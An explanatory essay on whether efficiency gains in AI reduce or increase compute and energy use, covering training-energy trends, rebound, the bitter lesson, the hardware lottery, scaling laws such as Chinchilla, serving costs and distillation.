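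Meta used its extra computing capacity for larger models. Between 2019 and 2021, the models that choose what Facebook users see grew 20-fold in size, while computing capacity for training grew 2.9-fold in a year and a half. Wu and colleagues found that using about four times as much energy per training step lowered a recommendation model's error by only 0.004, from about 0.79. They presented this as a reason to accept slightly worse models. Meta's models grew anyway, probably because a slightly better recommendation is valuable when billions of people see it. A company that values such small improvements can find a use for almost any saving.

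### Training energy from 2013 to 2025

Meta is one company, and most of its models at the time recommended posts and advertisements. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, looked for the same pattern across the field. Of the 897 notable models in Epoch AI's database, 234 had enough information for an estimate, and more than half of those worked with language.

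They estimated the energy used to train each model in three steps:

1. They worked out the chip-hours. For 131 models, developers had published both the training time and the number of chips. For the other 103, Morand and colleagues divided the training compute by 27% of the chip's peak speed, the share that the better-documented models typically achieved.
2. They multiplied the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, assuming that it ran at full load, and added the power used by the rest of the server.
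3. They added the data centre's overhead, mainly cooling. They put this at 75% of the computing equipment's energy in 2010, falling to 20% from 2018.

By step 1, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 10.4 million chip-hours. At a rated power of 700 watts, the chips use 7.3 gigawatt-hours. The overhead raises this to 8.7 gigawatt-hours, not counting the other parts of the servers.

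Morand and colleagues found that training energy grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. The trend is statistically clear, but a model's release date explains only 32% of the variation in energy use (on a logarithmic scale). Developers kept releasing small models that took little energy to train throughout the period, while the energy used by the most demanding ones kept rising.

Over the same years, the chips became exponentially more efficient, measured in operations per second per watt. Training energy would have fallen if developers had used them to do the same work, but models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total because developers also used many more chips. Making those chips accounted for an average of 23% of a model's carbon footprint.

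Cleaner electricity would not have stopped the growth in emissions. Morand and colleagues simulated a world in which the carbon released per unit of electricity fell by 25% every year from 2019. After six years, each kilowatt-hour would cause 0.75⁶ ≈ 18% of its original emissions, yet the carbon footprint of training still rose at a similar rate. An annual cut of 25% can offset energy use growing by only about a third a year, since 0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1, and it does not reduce emissions from making the chips. Such cuts also cannot continue for long, because the cleanest national grids still emit 15 to 20 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and a grid that starts at 400 grams would reach 20 in just over ten years.

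The individual estimates are rough. For BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, the method gave 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide because it assumed the wrong location and electricity supply. Published figures were between 50 and 80 tonnes. Errors of this size matter little to a trend in which models differ by factors of thousands. The choice of models could matter more, since the study excluded three quarters of the database for lack of information. It also leaves out the experiments that precede a final training run and all the energy used to serve the models.

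### What would have happened without the gains

Morand and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with rebound. They are, but they are consistent with other explanations too. Suppose that over some period chips became five times more efficient and the energy used for training rose tenfold. Training compute must then have risen 50-fold. There are at least three possibilities for what developers would have done with the old chips:

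- They would have trained the same models anyway. Energy use would have risen 50-fold, so the better chips prevented four fifths of it.
- They would have used the same amount of energy and trained smaller models. Energy use would have risen tenfold either way, and the rebound was 100%.
- They would have attracted less investment, because each dollar would have bought less capability. Energy use would have risen less than tenfold, and the better chips backfired.

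Recorded energy use is the same in all three cases, but only the first is good news about efficiency, and only the last is an example of the Jevons paradox.

Comparing models does not establish whether savings lead developers to build larger ones, because the newest chips and the largest budgets arrived in the same years. Even within a single year, the richest developers are likely to buy the best chips. A better test would need a change in efficiency unrelated to demand, or a direct measurement of how use responds to price. Economists have begun to attempt such measurements for AI.

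### Compute per parameter is mostly a measure of data

Morand and colleagues also asked whether better software and architectures had reduced the compute needed for training. They divided each model's training compute by its number of parameters, expecting the ratio to fall as designs improved. The ratio stayed level or rose, and they concluded that developers had used the software gains to build larger models.

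This measure cannot support that conclusion. In a language model, each training token takes about six operations per active parameter: two to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust it. Training compute is therefore roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens

and dividing by the total number of parameters gives

6 × training tokens × (active parameters ÷ total parameters)

For a dense model, the last factor is one, and compute per parameter is simply six times the number of training tokens. It shows how much text the developer used, whether or not the architecture was efficient. For a mixture of experts, it also falls when the developer adds parameters that most tokens never use. DeepSeek's figures show how misleading the result can be:

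| Model | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Active share of parameters | Training operations per parameter (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (dense) | 2 | 100% | 12 |
| V3 | 14.8 | 5.5% | 4.9 |
| V4-Flash | 32 | 4.6% | 8.8 |

V4-Flash needed about a quarter less training arithmetic in total than V3, because it has far fewer active parameters, and it is the stronger model on most tests. Yet measured by compute per parameter, it is almost twice as wasteful. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training text does the same total work but doubles the compute per parameter, so the smaller model is rated as more wasteful even if it is better.

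The amount of training data grew sharply, as Varoquaux and colleagues charted using the same Epoch AI database, and this growth is enough to explain why compute per parameter did not fall. A better measure of software efficiency is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which fell steeply every year in Ho and colleagues' estimates. This correction does not change the rise in training energy, but it makes the producer rebound look larger, because developers had bigger software savings to use than Morand and colleagues assumed. It still does not show that the savings caused the growth.

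### Eight years of nearly flat electricity use

If efficiency always led to more use of a resource, data centres should have used more electricity during the 2010s, when people moved their films, photographs and office work online. Several widely quoted studies extrapolated from indicators of demand, such as internet traffic, and concluded that data centres' electricity use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next.

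Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, estimated that the world's data centres used 205 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018, about 1% of the world's total and only 6% more than in 2010. They worked from the bottom up, combining data on how many servers and storage devices were in use, how they operated, and how the industry had changed, as AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) explains. The amount of computing grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, according to Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Each unit of computing therefore needed about a sixth as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010.

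Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that similar forecasts made during the internet boom around 2000 also failed, because the forecasters had poor data and underestimated improvements in data centres.

This history is evidence against the view that backfire is inevitable, but it does not rule out a large rebound. If cheaper computing caused all of the growth, the formula gives an elasticity of about 1.03, because a sixfold gain in efficiency with almost no change in energy use is a rebound of about 100%. If people would have moved their work online anyway, the rebound was much smaller, and the efficiency gains prevented something like a sixfold increase in electricity use. Supporters of efficiency usually assume that the growth would have happened anyway, and their critics usually assume that efficiency caused it, but the totals are not enough to determine who is right.

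The flat period ended partly because some of its savings were available only once. Companies had been moving work from small, inefficient server rooms to very large data centres. By Morand and colleagues' figures, cutting the overhead from 75% to 20% saves 31% of the electricity. The best data centres now have an overhead of about 10%, so eliminating it would save only another 9%. The remaining savings have to come from chips and software, and Wiesner and colleagues argue that chips are becoming harder to improve.

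*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) attributes the renewed growth in energy use to computing equipment, especially servers with AI chips, whose consumption has outweighed the savings on cooling. The paper examines sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. All five companies described more efficient facilities and cleaner electricity alongside continued expansion, but none offered a limit on total use.

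Gujral and colleagues propose that anyone who predicts a plateau should have to show where the savings from efficiency go and whether companies reinvest them in more computing. That is reasonable, and people who blame efficiency for the growth should likewise have to show that companies would have built less without the efficiency gains.

Wiesner and colleagues offer a reason to expect more reinvestment than in the 2010s. Demand for older services was limited because a person can watch only so many films in a day. Models that reason step by step can keep using more computation to improve an answer, and developers can train them by trial and error without running out of human-written text. Even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, Wiesner and colleagues expect companies to put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use. But customers will pay for extra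 reasoning only while a better answer is worth more to them than the computing costs, so they have little reason to pay for it on a routine question that a small model already answers correctly.

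## The view that performance and hardware decide, and cost follows

Some people think engineers adopt the design that scores best on the chips they can get, and that lower cost follows. They doubt the assumption, shared by people who think developers keep their savings and people who think developers spend them, that engineers set out to save something. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute normally adds ten points to a model's test score. A new design that adds ten points with no extra compute can also match the old score with a tenth of the compute, whether or not its designers wanted to save anything.

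### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had always won in the end. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially.
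2. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed. The only way to improve a program is then to build in more human knowledge of the task.
3. This helps for a while, but it makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computation, so progress levels off.
4. Soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available. Search and learning, which can use any amount of it, then overtake the hand-built methods.

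Sutton's examples include chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Cost is part of this argument, because its first step is about the price of computation. But a falling price encourages researchers to find methods that use more computation, which is the reverse of the case Hicks described.

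The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human knowledge had only moved into the design and training of networks. People design the convolutional layers that let a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and learning this ability from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training method and label the data. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including energy. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

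Sutton acknowledged that convolution was one of the few things modern vision networks still built in. The largest vision networks are now Transformers, which build in less knowledge about images, while networks designed for phones, such as MobileNetV4, still consist mostly of convolutions. Sutton's lesson therefore fits best where computation is plentiful, and Brooks's where it is scarce.

Brooks also warned that chips were improving more slowly. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models kept growing anyway, by about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chip performance that doubles every two years, the traditional pace, grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute must have come from larger budgets. Sutton's argument from falling prices does not explain those larger budgets.

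### The hardware lottery

Sutton's essay treats the winning methods as the best ones. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She called this a "hardware lottery".

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had the main training procedure, backpropagation, by the 1960s and deep convolutional networks by the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until about three decades later. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a neural network because they fetch data through a narrow channel and process it step by step. Graphics cards, developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised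 cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

Hooker expected such lotteries to continue because developing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. Chip makers therefore preferred to speed up methods that already had customers. Capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips built for matrix multiplication.

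Hooker acknowledged that her claim is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have failed on any hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence chip makers by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip, which creates a market for those chips. But this influence can entrench a network design that already dominates the market. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect designs that might be better in the long run.

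The hardware lottery is partly about cost, since a design that suits the available chips is cheaper to run on them. But here cost limits which ideas researchers can try, even if nobody is trying to save money. A researcher unconcerned with money will still abandon a design that takes a year to train.

### Why the Transformer replaced recurrent networks

The Transformer is a good test of these arguments because its designers explained their choice in terms of hardware. Before 2017, most of the best language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises what it has read:

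new state = f(previous state, next word)

A recurrent network cannot compute the state for word 50 until it has the state for word 49. During training, it must also work backwards through the text one word at a time to find out how to adjust the parameters. In *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, Uszkoreit (2017) gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To connect "bank" with "river", a recurrent network has to go through every word in between.

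Graphics cards are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. They are inefficient at processing a single sentence one step at a time, because each step involves few calculations. Engineers can process many sentences side by side, but training has to keep the intermediate results for all of them in memory, so fewer fit as the sentences get longer.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept only attention, which connects any two words directly. During training, a Transformer can process every position in a text at the same time. For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, they compared the two kinds of layer roughly like this:

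recurrent layer: n × d² operations, in n consecutive steps
attention layer: n² × d operations, in a fixed number of steps

With 50 tokens and 512 numbers per token, the recurrent layer needs about 13 million operations and attention needs about 1.3 million. But this comparison leaves out the Transformer's feed-forward network, which needs 2 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 million multiply-adds per token. A layer of the most common recurrent design, the LSTM, needs about 8 × 512², which is also 2.1 million. A full Transformer layer therefore does more arithmetic than an LSTM layer of the same width, but it had the advantage that a chip could do the arithmetic in parallel.

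Vaswani and colleagues listed training costs beside translation scores. The English-to-German scores below are in BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. An ensemble combines several trained models.

| Model | BLEU | Training cost (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 23 |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 |
| Recurrent system with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 20 |
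| Ensemble of Google's recurrent systems | 26.3 | 180 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 |

On English-to-German translation, the base Transformer beat every earlier system with a fraction of the training computation. The big Transformer took as much computation as Google's recurrent system and scored 3.8 BLEU points higher. On English-to-French, the base model took little computation but scored 38.1, below the recurrent system's 39.9, and only the big model set a record.

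The costs in this table are not counts of arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed. For the base model, which trained for 12 hours on eight chips, that gives

43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸

The estimated speed depends only on the type of chip, so if a design leaves its chips half idle, the estimate counts the idle time as computation. The column is labelled in operations, but it is closer to a measure of the cost of renting the chips.

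The Transformer is better evidence for the view that performance and hardware decide than for the view that scarcity produces cheap designs. Chip time costs money, and the team named the obstacle it wanted to remove and measured what it saved. But nobody had set the team a budget, and its main model used the saving to reach a higher score. The Transformer also made extra chips more useful, because a developer could keep many of them busy. In Acemoglu's terms, abundant chips encourage such a technology and scarce ones discourage it.

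Hardware has not permanently decided how attention is designed. Attention needed few operations in 2017 because the sentences it processed were short, but DeepSeek later adopted sparse attention to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

If efficiency is a by-product of better performance at larger scale, the largest gains should appear in the largest models. Researchers have tried to check this by breaking algorithmic progress into parts. They usually measure a new method by how much less compute it needs to match an old one. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

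In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions produced this gain. They trained small Transformers, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from an LSTM, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

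They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. To match an LSTM at a modest level of quality, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a higher level it needed 29 times less. This happens when errors fall at different rates. If an LSTM's avoidable error falls as compute^(−p) and a Transformer's falls faster, as compute^(−q), the saving grows as

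compute^(1 − p/q)

If q were twice p, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the saving ten times larger. If p and q were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found for the smaller improvements.

They extended these trends to the training runs of 2023, of about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
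|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically, so a developer with a small budget would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from chips.

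These comparisons count operations instead of chip time, so the Transformer's advantage would remain on a chip that ran recurrent networks at full speed. This is evidence that it did not win by hardware lottery alone. But engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say better settings might narrow the gap, so part of the LSTM's disadvantage may be a result of the lottery.

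The extrapolation is the weakest step. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* points out that an earlier version of the study estimated gains at 10²³ operations from experiments of at most 10¹⁸. That version put the total above 20,000-fold. The new total is lower partly because it stops at a smaller scale, but the sixfold difference is still a reason to treat both figures as rough.

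Better training text may matter more than any recent change in design. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes only 3.7-fold. All the recipes were Transformers, so the study leaves out the biggest design change, the move to Transformers itself. Patel and Han also think that many architectural improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, which a measure of savings at small scale misses.

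### Sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of progress from the test results of finished models. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each test a difficulty. The expected score is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% as capability increases. They then used the relation

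capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

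Equivalently, the same progress would raise capability by about 0.3 a year with no increase in compute. The best models improved by 0.55 a year. By this formula, compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year would account for the remaining 0.25. That is close to the fivefold growth reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Leading developers evidently used most of the improvement to make models more capable.

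The sixfold estimate is uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold gain, and the full range is from one (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they said they had too little data to test. This assumption conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' results.

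*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the training compute of the top models had risen nearly 5,000-fold, far more than its estimates of the gains from better methods. But better methods mattered much more for small models that reached a fixed score with less compute. Studies of the best models will therefore tend to support the view that scale decides, while studies of the cheapest adequate models will tend to support the view that cost does.

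None of these studies establishes why the gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because developers were already scaling up. If so, researchers were responding to the plentiful compute they expected to have, as the theory of induced innovation predicts, and efficiency did not simply follow from performance.

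### Designs that do not improve scores

Engineers have not designed networks for performance alone. GoogLeNet's designers set a limit on arithmetic before they designed the network, and MobileNet's designers gave up about a point of accuracy to cut arithmetic more than eightfold.

A more recent case is multi-query attention, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts as an advance because it made long texts practical, even though it lowered quality. Its successor, grouped-query attention, gets no credit under Patel and Han's method because it saves memory in serving rather than compute in training. Meta still used it in Llama 3.1 405B, and the obvious reason is the cost of serving.

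Someone who believes that performance determines design could answer that reading longer texts is itself a kind of performance. This answer works for some designs, but it does not explain the T5 model that Ainslie and colleagues converted to grouped-query attention, because the converted model's only advantage was speed.

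## Training budgets and serving bills: which cost pushes size up or down

Grouped-query attention lowers the cost of serving a model but barely reduces the cost of training it. Model size affects both costs, and lowering one may require raising the other. Two developers with equally tight budgets can therefore choose very different sizes for models of the same quality, depending on how much use they expect.

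### The 2020 case for very large models

Developers judge a language model during training by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that the loss followed simple power laws. For a model with as much training text as it can use,

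loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The arrangement of the parameters mattered much less. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a large model on little text and a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute^0.73. With ten times as much compute, the best model would be about five times as large, trained on about twice as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". But they noted that hardware constraints usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than this.

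"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) expected its rule to fail at or before about a trillion parameters, where its formulas contradicted each other because the recommended amount of text was too small to support the predicted loss. Meanwhile, developers built larger models but hardly increased the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

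### Chinchilla: the same budget, a quarter of the size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each as the square root of compute.

They gave two reasons for the disagreement. First, training changes a model's parameters in steps that shrink on a schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. A model they measured partway through therefore looked worse than it would have after a shorter run planned to end at that point. Second, many of their models were small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

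Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and read 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was better in 51 of the subjects. It also needs about a quarter of the memory and arithmetic that Gopher needs to serve.

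The best model became four times smaller because someone had measured the trade-off more carefully, while the budget and the price of compute stayed the same. A shift towards smaller models is therefore not always a response to cost pressure.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the trade-off in three ways, and the one that fits a formula for the loss is weaker than the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and found that the published formula did not fit it well. Under the other two estimates, which do not rely on the formula, the best size grows as compute^0.50 and compute^0.49.

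### What a training budget buys

Chinchilla read 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule of thumb. With that ratio, the compute for training is

C = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

and the best size for a given amount of compute is

parameters = √(C ÷ 120)

A run of 10²⁵ operations is therefore enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected similar numbers, with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations for 280 billion parameters.

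Now suppose compute becomes four times cheaper and the developer's budget stays the same. The developer can afford 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the best model has twice as many parameters, about 580 billion. The whole saving goes into the larger model, so producer rebound is exactly 100%. Under the 2020 rule, the model would have grown by a factor of 4^0.73 ≈ 2.8.

Users of the larger model still benefit if the price of compute for serving has also fallen fourfold. Each token takes twice as much arithmetic but costs half as much as before.

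### Adding the serving bill

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes only the cost of training into account. Serving takes about two operations per parameter per token. Dividing the compute for serving by the compute for training gives

(2 × parameters × tokens served) ÷ (6 × parameters × training tokens) = tokens served ÷ (3 × training tokens)

Serving a dense model takes more computation than training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. This threshold doesn't depend on the model's size, because the number of parameters cancels out. For the 290-billion-parameter model, it is about 17 trillion tokens. If the model handles 10¹⁵ tokens, or a million tokens each for a billion people, serving takes 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 58 times as many as training.

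A developer who expects that much use should accept a more expensive training run if it makes each token cheaper. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far to go. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute:

total = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

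To find combinations of size and text with the same loss, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (training tokens)^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text were. Of the remaining two terms, one falls as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text, so a developer can remove parameters and make up for it with more text.

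For example, suppose a model must match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model sized to minimize training cost, and will serve 10¹³ tokens. The cheapest choice has 13.6 billion parameters and is trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training it takes about 29% more compute (0.453 × 2.84 ≈ 1.29), but serving each token takes 55% less. Sardana and colleagues put the total saving at 28%. By the same formula, the smaller model breaks even once it has served about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger one would have been trained on. The gain is small when a model serves few tokens. To match a 7-billion-parameter model and serve only 10¹¹ tokens, the best size is 6 billion parameters.

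Counting operations understates how much a model's size affects the bill. A chip generating answers may reach only 1% of its peak speed because it spends most of its time waiting for memory, while a chip used for training typically reaches 40 to 60%. Sardana and colleagues considered a 70-billion-parameter model that handles 2 trillion tokens. The best size for training alone takes only 1.3% more operations than the best size for training and serving together, but in dollars it costs 36% more than the cheapest size. The 1% figure dates from 2022, and a provider that processes many requests together should do better, so the gap in dollars is probably smaller for a busy service.

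Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling across that whole range. However, only the smallest model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the gains from extra text were smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts. The best size for a heavily used model is therefore probably somewhat larger than a calculation based on that formula implies.

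The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of text. A developer who has run out of good text can't train a small model for longer without repeating some of it. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so a shortage of text is a reason to build a larger model.

### Mixtures of experts have two sizes

These formulas are for dense models. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count towards the compute for training and serving.

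DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly the same as for the 290-billion-parameter dense model above. V4-Pro has five and a half times as many parameters in total but a sixth as many active ones, so it needs about a sixth as much arithmetic to serve each token. Serving still overtakes training after three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, because the active parameters cancel out in the same way. For V4-Pro, that is about 100 trillion tokens.

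V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio, but about 670 for each active parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues did not train mixtures of experts, so their results don't show which parameter count to use.

### Llama's small models and long training runs

Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, are the clearest case of a developer choosing size with serving in mind. Sardana and colleagues report that the lower cost of running smaller models inspired the series, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) says the models were designed for a serving budget. The table's figures for training compute are approximate because they use the same formula for every model.

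| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Training operations (10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 1,000 | 143 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2,000 | 286 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15,000 | 1,875 | 7.2 |

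Llama 3 8B took more training compute than Chinchilla, although it has about a ninth as many parameters. With the same compute, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would have built a model of about 77 billion parameters. Meta instead trained a smaller model on more text, so running it takes less computation.

The first LLaMA and Llama 3 are nearly the same size, but training Llama 3 took about 17 times as much compute, mostly because it used 15 times as much text.

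### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o, and stopped offering GPT-4.5 to them that July.

The price would have mattered less if GPT-4.5 had been clearly the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Later data also suggest that it was not the best. In December 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of OpenAI's models on its own capability index, which combines many tests. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures,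 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss after pre-training than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902), but o3 scored higher on the index (149 compared with 137) because of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the relative cost of the two stages of training. Developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so tripling post-training compute added only 2% to the total. After the reasoning methods of late 2024, this improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million and get the same performance. These figures are rough, and the saving varies from test to test.

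OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because a larger model makes every reinforcement learning experiment slower and more expensive, since the model has to write its attempts at every task. This kind of training has the same cost structure as serving, so developers have a reason to prefer small models even before they have any users. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Epoch AI mentions lower serving costs as another possible motive but doubts that they were decisive, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then made a smaller copy.

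A much larger training run would also have taken chips that OpenAI needed for customers and experiments. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend set by earlier GPT models. Transformer reported an estimate that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 had gone to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

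GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected the pause in the growth of training runs to be short, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, after which expanding it further is no longer cheap.

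### Training a large model and serving a small one

With distillation, a developer can pay once to train a large model, then serve most users a smaller, cheaper one that imitates it.

Suppose the 290-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is used to teach a model a tenth of its size, which trains on the same amount of text. Training both takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.0 × 10²⁵. If the small model then handles all 10¹⁵ tokens, serving falls from 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations to 5.8 × 10²⁵, and the total falls by 88%. The saving depends on users accepting the small model's answers. Training small models this way also weakens the argument for limiting the size of the large one, because the developer can spread its training cost over several of them.

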